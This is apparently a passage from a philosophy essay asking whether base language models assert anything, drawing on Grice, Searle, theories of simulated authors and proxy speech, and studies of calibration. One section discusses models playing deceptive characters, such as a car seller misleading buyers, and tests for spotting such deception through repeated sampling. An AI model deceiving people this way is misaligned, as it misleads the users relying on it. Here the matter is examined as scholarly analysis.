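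A base model would fail Grice's test even if Tiehen were wrong. To predict the con man in the novel well, a model may need to represent that he wants the tourist to think that Sydney is the capital and to take him for a sincere guide. A model that represented this perfectly would have an excellent theory of mind, but the intention would still be the con man's. To assert something itself, the model would need an intention about its own reader. Pretraining gives it none, because the loss depends only on the text, not on what readers come to believe. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* makes a related point about chatbots, whose training reflects what crowd workers preferred on average, not the current user's state of mind. A base model lacks even this indirect connection with an audience.

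Williams and Bayne list Reto Gubelmann (*Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)*, 2024) among the philosophers who deny that chatbots can form the intentions that assertion requires. Gubelmann also stresses that language models have no interests of their own. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest a weaker requirement, that a speaker needs only an objective, which machines more plausibly have. This doesn't much strengthen the case that base models assert, because their pretraining objective is to predict tokens and doesn't involve hearers.

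In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton objects that Grice's conditions are too demanding as a test of who can take part in language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well, but presumably doesn't intend the caregiver to recognize any intentions. This is a good reason to drop Grice's conditions about recognition. But the child is still trying to get a response from the caregiver, and a base model has no counterpart to that.

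### Whose conversation is it?

For Stalnaker, asserting something is proposing to add it to what the participants in a conversation take for granted. Pretraining has no participants, so the best case for assertion by a base model comes when someone uses it. A user might give it the transcript of a helpful assistant's conversations and add a new question. The reply looks like a proposal that the user can accept or reject. But unless someone stops the program at the end of the reply, the model also writes the user's next question. It predicts both sides with the same weights, and it receives the whole transcript as one sequence of tokens, whoever wrote them. If the user has a partner in the conversation, it is the assistant in the transcript, which is a simulated author.

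Stalnaker's own definition of presupposition seems more favourable to machines. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes a 1973 passage in which he says that a speaker presupposes something by being disposed to talk *as if* taking it for granted, and as if assuming that the audience recognises this. A base model's continuation of a dialogue often fits this description, since it treats what the characters have agreed on as settled. But it does so for everyone in the document. The con man and the tourist treat Sydney as the capital, and when the con man laughs about it with an accomplice in the next scene, those two treat Canberra as the capital. A good predictor keeps track of both conversations, as the novelist does, without taking part in either.

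Rejecting a base model's output also differs from rejecting an assertion. If a friend says that Sydney is the capital and the traveller replies "No, it isn't", the claim stays out of the common ground, but both of them know that the friend made it. A user who dislikes a continuation can delete it and sample another, which the model generates from a context that doesn't include the first.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* adds a moral requirement to this picture of conversation. It argues that paradigm cases of assertion depend on "discursive respect", a disposition to take a partner's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly. On this view, people who benefit from such respect in a joint project ought to return it, and those who don't are "mooching". People don't owe language models this respect, so models can't be showing it to people.

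The argument about base models doesn't depend on the claim about what people owe to models, which is open to question because it is hard to establish without already knowing what models are like. Someone who types "What is the capital of Australia?" presumably wants to know the answer. A base model may continue with "What is the capital of Brazil?", because exam papers and quiz sheets contain lists of questions. It gives a helpful answer only when the context makes one likely, so its output depends on the document's apparent purpose, which may not match the user's.

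### Defending a claim and taking it back

The commitment account looks more promising for machines because it assumes less about the speaker's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* quotes the philosopher John MacFarlane's version, on which asserting something commits a person to withdrawing it, in any future context, if someone shows that it is untrue. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots already behave much like people with such commitments. The chatbots defend their claims, explain their reasons, mostly avoid blatant contradictions, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported.

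A base model can also produce all of this behaviour, but which kind it produces depends on the document. In each of the imaginary documents below, one person has said that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and another asks, "Are you sure?"

| Document | Who said "Sydney" | A likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a quiz show | A flustered contestant | The contestant switches to Canberra |
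| Quarrel on a web forum | A poster who never admits a mistake | The poster tells the other person to look it up |
| Comedy sketch | A pompous tour guide | The guide explains that Canberra is a suburb of Sydney |

The model is committed to neither the contestant's retraction nor the guide's defence. It can also produce a retraction of a true claim. If a pupil has correctly answered "Canberra", and the transcript shows the pupil giving way every time the teacher frowns, the model will probably continue the text after another frown by having the pupil take the answer back.

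This behaviour doesn't settle the matter on its own, because a commitment is an obligation and people can fail to meet their obligations. A man who storms out when someone challenges his claim is still committed to it, and others may ask him to defend it. Leighton distinguishes responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. A system is responsive if it adjusts and repairs what it says in ways that keep a conversation working. It owns the norms if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. Leighton credits language models with responsiveness but not ownership.

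Base models are responsive only in a qualified way, because a good predictor avoids contradictions in a textbook but produces them in an interview with an evasive politician. They also lack the ownership implied by MacFarlane's phrase "any future context". They can write a retraction, but they never have an obligation to retract. If the forum poster turns out to be wrong on Monday, people can ask the poster to admit it on a different forum on Tuesday. A base model's context on Tuesday is another document, and sampling on Monday didn't change its weights, so nothing from Monday's exchange carries over. A user could paste Monday's quarrel into the new context, but the model would continue it as it would a quarrel between two strangers.

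### When is a rule in force?

Williamson's rule is that one must assert only what one knows. *Making AI Intelligible* lists four rivals, which require the claim to be true, or the speaker to have warrant for it, to believe they know it, or to rationally believe they know it. If a base model did believe that Canberra is the capital, writing "Sydney" on the exam paper would violate all five rules. But the model can only violate a rule that applies to it. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force.

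A rule of assertion can apply to a speaker who is rewarded for breaking it. Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting "Sydney" on the exam paper, but the con man also gets what he wants by saying "Sydney", and the rule applies to him. His trick works only because the tourist expects people to follow it. Whether the rule applies to a speaker must therefore depend on something other than what the speaker is rewarded for saying. Williams and Bayne mention two proposals, that the speaker must understand the rule and that the speaker must intentionally commit to it. Butlin and Viebahn propose that others must be able to sanction the speaker. A base model doesn't commit to following a rule of assertion, and its training gives it no reason to do so.

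A base model can use the rules of assertion to predict text without those rules applying to its own output. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* points out that people rightly interpret a chess program's outputs as moves, even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. This seems to suggest that a program might also assert without commitment. But a chess program has been set to play one side against an opponent, and the game depends on what it does. A base model that continues the published record of a game writes both players' moves, including the blunders if the players are weak, and when it writes "Black resigns", nobody has resigned. The rules of chess help it predict the record, but it isn't playing. Rules of assertion likewise help it predict what honest people write, and what liars write to people who expect honesty.

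### Twelve models and Moore's paradox

If understanding the norm of assertion were enough to make a speaker subject to it, it would matter how well language models understand that norm. One way to test this is with the sentence from Moore's paradox, "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", which is absurd unless the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences built from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". They gave each proposition a Moorean ending ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). They told the model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and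 the contradictions least, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted this more often than the same words as a sincere statement, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. The setting alone doesn't explain the increase, because the harmless sentence gained only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin wasn't reading from the worksheet, lost 4 points with reasoning and gained 10 without.

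The models could have reached these judgements by working out what Robin must believe to say such a thing, or by recalling a rule about such sentences. To find out, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that Robin might be in. They asked each model what she would be likely to say in each situation, and separately which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still feels and believes that it is unsafe. Nearly all the models answered that she could say it is unsafe. This fits a rule that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence.

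The two sets of answers often conflicted. Most models said Robin would not say the Moorean sentence on the skywalk, but when given the sentence, they named the skywalk as a place where she might have said it. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their earlier answers had excluded. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent throughout. The written reasoning suggests a cause, since when the sentence came without context, 70% of the reasoning traces cited the paradox or a rule about sincere assertion and then rejected the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

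None of the 12 models was a base model, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about base models. The Gemma 4 models were the instruction-tuned versions, the Qwen3.5 and K2-Horizon models had reasoning modes that developers add in post-training, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is a commercial assistant. Much of the models' information about the paradox could have come from pretraining, since philosophers have written about it for decades, but the experiment can't separate that from the effects of post-training.

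Researchers could run a similar test on a base model by measuring the probability it gives to Robin's words after "Robin told her manager" and after "Robin read from the worksheet". If the probability changed in the right way, that would show that pretraining teaches a model how people use assertions. It would not show that the model makes any, because the test is about Robin's speech, and someone can know the rules of chess without playing a game. A base model will also readily write Moore's sentence, without any absurdity, after "Moore's best-known example is".

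### Taking the human features out of assertion

So far the base model has not qualified as asserting under any theory, but the theories may be flawed. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that theories of assertion are "parochial" because they treat incidental features of human speakers as essential. They propose identifying the parts of a theory that concern only humans and replacing them with something more general.

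Cappelen and Dever apply this approach to predication, the act of attributing a property to something. The philosopher Peter Hanks has argued that even wasps do this. Trainers use sugar to teach wasps to fly towards the smell of TNT, and by flying to an object, a wasp classifies it as smelling of TNT. If predication is whatever has the function of producing judgements that guide action, then a credit-scoring program may predicate "high risk" of a loan applicant. Cappelen and Dever predict that similar work on assertion would produce a notion that fits machine learning systems. They don't do that work, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category.

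Hanks holds that predicating a property of something already involves committing oneself, so any system that predicates also asserts. On this view, a base model would assert that the capital of Australia is Canberra in one document and Sydney in the next. The view also has trouble with suppositions, because someone who says "Suppose the capital of Australia is Canberra" attributes a property to Canberra without claiming that Canberra has it.

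The other suggestion is to use whichever notion of assertion gives an audience the most knowledge. This suits base models better. Readers would gain knowledge by treating a model's continuation of an encyclopedia article as a claim and lose it by treating its continuation of a failed exam the same way, so the principle would count only the first as an assertion. But people can learn just as much from a thermometer by treating it as a reliable instrument, so the principle gives no reason to call the encyclopedia text an assertion rather than a useful sign of the facts.

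Williams and Bayne reply that anyone who takes this position has to build the revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever attempt neither. This demand is reasonable, because we can always widen a concept until it includes machines, and we need some reason to think that the wider concept is still a concept of assertion. Williams and Bayne also doubt that the existing theories are too human-centred.

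In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that such abilities come together, so anything that answers questions also has beliefs and desires. They reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just" predicting text, comparing it to the claim that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. They also deny that strange mistakes show that ChatGPT lacks a mind, since children make plenty of them.

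Both warnings apply to base models as well. A base model could predict tokens and also have beliefs, and its falsehoods don't prove that it has none. But the case against its making assertions is that even if it has beliefs and a theory of mind, these aren't connected to its sentences in the way that assertion requires.

The book's starting point is also harder to apply to a base model. Observers of ChatGPT meet much the same helpful character each time, so it is natural to describe the output as that character's answers. With a base model, the character changes with the preceding text, so asking for the capital of France may produce "Paris", a list of further questions or a pupil's wrong answer.

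*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* objects that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, or where Grice went wrong. To cover base models, a theory that answered those questions for ChatGPT would also have to identify which of the many authors a base model simulates, if any, speaks for the model.

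## If the model asserts nothing, does anyone else?

When a base model continues an encyclopedia article with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the sentence reads like somebody's claim. If the model isn't making the claim, the simulated author might be, that is, the encyclopedist who seems to be writing. It might also be the claim of a real person or organization, such as the user who sampled the sentence or the company that trained the model.

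### What a novelist does

The simulated author resembles a character in a novel. When a con man in a novel tells a tourist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, he asserts it within the story, and the tourist can later accuse him of lying, but the novelist has made no claim about Australia.

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary meanings, but only the reporter has to follow the rules of assertion. She commits herself to the truth of her claims and to believing them. She must be able to give evidence for them, and they must not already be obvious to everyone. These rules don't apply to Murdoch, so she can invent a lieutenant without being mistaken or insincere.

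According to Searle, Murdoch pretends to assert things without intending to deceive anyone, as someone playing charades might pretend to be Nixon. She really writes the sentences, just as a child pretending to drive a parked car really turns the wheel. Conventions that suspend the usual rules make the pretence possible. In first-person stories, the author often pretends to *be* someone, as Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson. Other philosophers think a novelist invites readers to imagine things instead of pretending to assert them.

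Neither account fits a base model. Pretending requires an intention to pretend, and inviting readers to imagine something requires an intention about those readers. Pretraining is no more likely to give a model these intentions than the intention to inform.

The encyclopedia article raises a further problem, because nobody has presented it as fiction. Searle holds that only the author's intentions make a text fiction, not its wording or meaning. Murdoch's opening could have appeared word for word in the biography of a real lieutenant. If a base model had produced it, there would be no author whose intentions could settle whether it was fiction. There might also be no fictional character to do the asserting, since Searle thinks Murdoch creates her lieutenant by pretending to refer to him.

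Perhaps the reader can supply the missing pretence. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by the philosopher Fintan Mallory that people who talk to a chatbot treat it as a fictional speaker, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. They object that this treats chatbots like calculators, when chatbots are in substance much closer to human speakers. The objection isn't decisive, because a close resemblance to the real thing doesn't rule out pretence. Children playing in a retired fire engine are still only pretending to fight a fire. Mallory's proposal can therefore explain why a base model's output feels like somebody's claim. But the claim exists only in the reader's pretence, which isn't enough for a reader who wants to know the capital of Australia.

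Novelists sometimes commit themselves to facts. Searle tests for this by asking what would count as a mistake. If Holmes and Watson take an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, because the stories are set in the real London. Searle also takes the opening remark of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. If a base model continues a Holmes story with the same impossible route, the story has a flaw, but nobody has committed to getting London right. The route may even be a good prediction if the story so far reads like the work of a careless imitator.

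### Linda, David and whoever is telling the story

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in February 2026, keeps the comparison with fiction but doesn't require anyone to pretend. On this view, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many "personas", including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that a chatbot's users mostly deal with. Only the claim about pretraining concerns base models. Whether post-training merges the language model with the character is a separate question.

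Marks and colleagues give an example in which a person began a story and the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished it. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been pursuing it for months. When she asks, he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modelling the story's implicit author as well as what Linda and David believe, intend and want. They think it makes sense to discuss David's beliefs and goals, but doubt whether we should attribute any to the language model itself.

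This way of talking is reasonable, and it is useful because David's ambition explains the lukewarm reference. But it doesn't give David beliefs outside the story. Searle makes the same point about the sentence "Holmes never got married". It is true as a statement about the stories, which anyone can check against Conan Doyle's books, but not as a statement about history, because there was no Holmes. Similarly, David's reference is an assertion only within the story.

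The implicit author is a more interesting candidate, because the passage about Linda and David could come from a short story, whose writer would only be pretending to assert it, or from a management textbook describing a real case, whose writer would be asserting it. One could ask a human writer which it was, but with a model one can only sample further to see whether a plot twist or a list of discussion questions follows, and different samples may continue differently.

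A simulated author can also be a real person. Marks and colleagues mention speeches by Barack Obama, which a language model can continue well only if it models Obama. If a base model adds a sentence to one of those speeches, Obama has not asserted that sentence, even if he would agree with it.

### Which speaker?

"The simulated author" is often not one definite person. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a base model prompted to hold conversations is role-playing "all the way down", with no authentic voice of its own behind the characters.

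Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks ChatGPT to think of an object and tries to guess it. According to the researchers, ChatGPT doesn't settle on an object, but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, it names an object that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The researchers think the same is true of characters. Many possible speakers are compatible with a text, and the range narrows as the text gets longer.

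*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* objects that pretrained models predict what comes next rather than simulate a character speaking. That prediction implicitly covers a distribution of characters and what each would say.

Suppose the opening of an article is 70% likely to be by a careful encyclopedist, who would write "Canberra" 99% of the time, and 30% likely to be by a hoaxer, who would write it 20% of the time. Both would otherwise write "Sydney". A model that predicts well gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.75, which is neither author's own probability. If the model draws "Sydney", the chance that the author is the hoaxer rises from 30% to 97%. An ordinary speaker exists before deciding what to say, but here a random draw picks the sentence, which then largely determines who the speaker is. We can still say that the author of the finished text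 asserts something, but no such author produced it.

Shanahan and colleagues nevertheless find it useful to talk about characters when classifying falsehoods. People say false things because they are mistaken, because they want to deceive, or because they are making things up. A system without beliefs or intentions can literally do only the last of these, but it can play a character who is mistaken or deceptive. Sampling repeatedly should help to tell these cases apart.

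| Kind of falsehood | What the system is doing | What repeated sampling shows |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | Producing an answer with nothing to settle it | Answers with widely varying meanings |
| Error in "good faith" | Playing a truthful speaker, with wrong information in its weights | Much the same answer each time |
| "Deliberate" deception | Playing a deceiver | Perhaps the same answer each time, but different answers for listeners who know different things |

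Their example of good faith is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When asked who the champions are, it names France, as a knowledgeable person would have done in 2018. For deception, they imagine a base model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. A dishonest dealer would give a false impression of a car's age to a buyer who knew only its mileage, and of its mileage to a buyer who knew only its age, so a person who posed as each buyer in turn could expose the trick.

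These tests work only if the character stays the same from one prompt to the next. A base model names Canberra in the encyclopedia and Sydney in the failed exam, but neither document contains a deceiver. Varying answers to a single prompt are also ambiguous. In the example of the encyclopedist and the hoaxer, the answers would vary because either could be the author, even though each has a fairly settled answer. Even when a test identifies a liar, the liar is a character, which leaves open whether the model is dishonest.

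### Reviews of films that don't exist

Some critics doubt that language models simulate speakers at all, and their best evidence comes from hallucination, the production of plausible but invented detail. Users asked ChatGPT to play famously truthful characters and review films that don't exist. Its version of *Star Trek*'s Mr Spock reviewed the film, though one might expect a faithful simulation to say that he had never heard of it.

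Text prediction easily explains this. People who haven't seen a film rarely post reviews of it, so nearly all the reviews in a training corpus come from people who have an opinion to report. Something similar happened when a user asked ChatGPT to compare two imaginary websites. *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs* expresses the general suspicion that talk of simulators adds little to saying that a model predicts the next token in its training data. ChatGPT is a post-trained model, but the explanation from text prediction relies on what people write online, so it should apply to base models at least as well.

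Defenders of the simulator view reply that the model is simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional, so it's unclear why his world should contain only our films. A human writing Spock's review of a book called *Warp Drives for Dummies* would also invent the book's contents.

Marks and colleagues have another reply for errors that look out of character. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the real boiling point. Either way, the author is still trying to portray the character. That would not be so if the number were there for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Likewise, a model that can't tell real films from invented ones may be portraying a truthful critic badly.

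The replies show that hallucination doesn't refute the simulator view, but they make it hard to see what would. If a defender can choose the speaker's world after reading the text, then any text can be read as the sincere speech of someone in some world. A defender could try to say in advance when Spock will admit ignorance, for example when a friend asks whether he has seen the film. But people admit this in conversation, so someone who explains the model only as a text predictor would expect the same.

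The reply about other worlds also weakens the case that simulated authors tell *us* anything. If Spock is sincerely reviewing a film that exists in his world, his sincerity gives us no reason to think it exists in ours. A base model could also write a sober encyclopedia entry about a town that doesn't exist, and a defender could say that the entry's author is an honest person who lives in a world with that town. The simulated author's honesty therefore wouldn't show a reader whether the town is real.

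### Publishing a sample

The case is much simpler when a real person adopts the words. If a travel writer samples "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from a model and publishes it in a guidebook under her own name, she has asserted it. Readers can ask her how she knows, and if the sentence had named Sydney instead, the mistake would be hers. She is answerable for the sentence even though she didn't compose it, just as politicians are answerable for speeches that somebody else drafted.

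A sampled text is like the script of a play. Searle compares a script to a recipe because it mostly tells actors what to do, and the pretending begins when they perform it. A base model's text isn't a set of directions, but whether it is used to assert something also depends on who uses it and how. A novelist could give the travel writer's sentence to a character without asserting it. A researcher who prints it in an appendix of sample outputs asserts only that the model produced it.

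### Sending a child for flour

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, suggests that a machine can be a proxy, speaking on behalf of a person or company, even when nobody reads its sentence before it reaches its audience. He imagines that Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak for herself in the shop, but if anyone later asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer. Similarly, in a *proxy assertion*, one party asserts something through another's words.

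Nickel wrote before modern language models and had in mind systems such as those that turn a digital map into driving directions. A company can be responsible for the directions its system gives from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, even though nobody there has considered that route. Such a system can even be insincere in a sense. For example, a coffee retailer might pay the engineers to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Companies may also try to escape responsibility, as in Nickel's example of an airline-ticket seller whose system has missed a recent price rise. The seller argues that the sales aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions.

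Proxy assertion needs a *principal*, someone in Bart's position. Williams and Bayne object that conversations with chatbots usually have no clear candidate. They contrast such conversations with a case from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. Few people or organisations have given a general-purpose chatbot such blanket endorsement. Nickel allows for this, since he thinks responsibility for a machine's speech lies with persons or companies "or with nobody at all".

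The principal is even harder to find with a base model. A developer that endorsed everything its model might write would be committed to both Canberra and Sydney being Australia's capital, and to every lie the con man tells. A user who types the opening of an encyclopedia article to look up a capital can't be the principal either. Lisa can tell a shopkeeper something on Bart's behalf, but she can't do the same when the listener is Bart himself, least of all with something he doesn't know.

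A company could still create a principal by putting the model to a narrower use. It might give a base model the openings of encyclopedia articles, publish the continuations under its own name as a guide to world capitals, and promise to correct errors. Readers could then hold the company to what it published, much as they hold the travel writer to her book.

Williams and Bayne's second objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even here. Some proxies only read out a script, so they assert nothing themselves. Others are free to interpret what their principal thinks, and they do make assertions about the principal's beliefs, but they then need whatever abilities assertion normally requires. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use proxy assertion to show that a *chatbot* is more than a conduit. It is less of a problem for the guide to world capitals, where the company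 can make the assertions and the model can be a conduit, although an unusual one, because nobody at the company wrote the script.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether responsibility can be assigned to owners in this way. It argues that the commitments and entitlements of speech hold between particular speakers, so chatbots create a distinctively interpersonal gap in responsibility. This worry seems fair when a chatbot makes a promise to a lonely user, because a company's liability isn't the same as having someone keep the promise. It matters less for a guidebook, whose readers never thought they had a personal relationship with its publisher.

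A reader therefore has nobody to hold responsible for most of what a base model writes. On Brandom's account, someone who repeats a claim can normally refer challenges back to the original speaker. A user who repeats a sampled sentence to a friend can't do this and has to answer "How do you know?" alone. Sparrow et al. (2025) also draw on Brandom in *The Testimony Gap*, where they argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

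## How can a base model's output be informative if nothing is asserted?

A person can learn that it is raining because a colleague says so, or because the colleague walks in with a wet umbrella and says nothing. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between a person telling us something and our being able to tell something by observing that person. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* calls the first kind of source an informant and the second an indicator. Learning from an informant is testimony, which an article about chatbots in Communications of the ACM describes as involving a speech act of assertion. So if a base model asserts nothing, and no person or company has adopted its words, its readers don't get testimony, but they may still have an indicator.

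In his 1957 paper analysing speakers' intentions, Paul Grice also discussed a kind of meaning that involves no intentions. For example, smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles. Grice called this natural meaning. It requires the facts to be as indicated, so if there is no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. Three rings on a bus bell, by contrast, mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted.

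A sentence about Canberra has conventional content, just as the bell does. A base model's producing the sentence might also be a sign that Canberra is the capital, as smoke is a sign of fire. One sentence can't establish this, since the same model sometimes produces "Sydney". People rely on smoke because it usually comes from fires, and a reader of a base model's output needs to know of a similar regularity between its sentences and the facts.

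A regularity can be informative even if it isn't anything's function. People can count a tree's rings to find its age because a tree in a seasonal climate adds about one ring a year, though the rings don't have the function of recording age. A base model's output can therefore be informative even if pretraining gives it no descriptive function.

### Asking a calculator

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbpots' output is literally meaningless, as most theories of meaning imply. But someone who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something, and Mallory thinks an adequate theory must explain how. Mallory proposes that the user plays a game of make-believe in which a fictional character has answered.

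Make-believe can teach people about real things. Somebody who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn roughly where Crotone is. Mallory thinks using a pocket calculator is similar. Nobody at the factory wrote the answer to a particular sum, so there is no intention behind the "2" on the display. The user treats the mark as a numeral anyway, as though the calculator had answered a question.

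Make-believe can't explain how a calculator's user learns the sum, because people who consult a Ouija board for fun pretend in much the same way and learn nothing. According to Mallory, we can trust a calculator because its outputs correspond reliably and systematically to those of a mathematical function. A base model's sentences probably have their ordinary content without anyone pretending, so the reader may not need make-believe at all, but the outputs must still be reliable. Mallory doubts that there can be a general theory of what people can learn from chatbots, because so much depends on each system's design and training data.

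Mallory's forthcoming chapter, *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, goes beyond comparing language models with instruments and classifies them as instruments. "Stochastic" means that chance affects the reading. A stochastic kitchen scale might show 498 grams, then 503, then 499 for the same bag of flour. A careful cook would weigh the bag several times and check whether the reading included the bag itself. Users of a base model likewise need to know how much the model's answers vary and what they measure.

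Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the ways people judge more familiar sources don't easily carry over to chatbots. This is a good reason to test models directly, as one would test a new instrument, rather than judge them by how their prose reads.

### Passing on knowledge without asserting

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari argues that people gain knowledge from a machine's sentences in a different way than from one another's. On this view, refusing to call the machine's sentences assertions is more than a dispute about wording, even if people can learn from them just as reliably. A traveller who asks a friend relies on the friend's discursive respect, the concern for a partner's conversational goal that Almotahari denies to language models.

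Almotahari poses a dilemma for the suggestion that models make "quasi-assertions". If quasi-assertions depend on cooperation, models can't make them. If they don't, quasi-assertions pass on knowledge differently from paradigm assertions, perhaps as a reliable clock does. Almotahari adds that crediting models with "quasi-respect" wouldn't help, because real respect entitles the speaker to respect in return, and nothing in present models creates that entitlement.

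One can object that a traveller may learn a train time from a clerk who has no respect for travellers. Almotahari could reply that assertion requires only the *ability* to cooperate, which the clerk has. Whether or not that reply works, passing on information isn't enough for asserting, since the wet umbrella does it too. Almotahari adds that some animal signals don't fall clearly on either side of Craig's distinction and may be a better comparison for language models than clocks. That comparison suits base models less well, because an alarm call presumably has the function of warning other animals.

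A friend who is unsure of Australia's capital can tell the traveller so. The reader of a base model must instead choose a context that makes right answers likely, and then check how much the answers vary.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can test a language model in the same way on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) and the model gives each one a probability. Open questions are harder to test because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration for meanings.

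1. They gave the model a question and sampled 50 answers.
2. They grouped the answers that meant the same thing, using another language model where the wording varied.
3. They took the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence.
4. They checked whether that answer matched the reference answer.

A model is *semantically calibrated* if, over many questions, answers with a 70% share are right about 70% of the time. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, all 50 answers would be the same and the share would carry no information.

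The pretraining objective doesn't refer to groups of answers, so it is surprising that this kind of calibration appears. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by the loss. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model's top answer has a share of 70% but agrees with the text only 60% of the time. Lowering that share to 60% and raising the other answers in proportion would reduce the part of the loss that depends on the answer's meaning from about 0.70 to 0.67. Pretraining should find such simple improvements, so a well-trained model should have few left.

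The improvement isn't always simple, because the model produces one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, training has to change the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The", which begin different versions of the answer. This is feasible only if the network can estimate from the question alone how likely each meaning is, though it doesn't have to identify the right one. That seems plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a long mathematical problem, where the final answer may depend on steps that the model hasn't yet written.

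Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and support this with weaker theorems and an experiment. For five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. Where the add-on could learn the distribution easily, the model was also well calibrated.

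The main study included more than 650 tests of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Written reasoning (mathematics) |
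|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Only base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated. When base models reasoned in writing first, their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of their answers. A reader who used that share as a measure of confidence would have trusted these answers too little.

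Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. If a weak model's top answers have a 20% share and are right 20% of the time, the model is usually wrong, but a reader can still use the shares to judge how far to trust its answers.

### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose a user samples 100 answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" and 70 of them, in various wordings, name Canberra. If the model is semantically calibrated, then across many questions where the most common answer makes up about 70% of the samples, that answer will be right about 70% of the time. The count varies by chance, so an answer the model gives 70% of the time will usually appear between 61 and 79 times in 100 samples.

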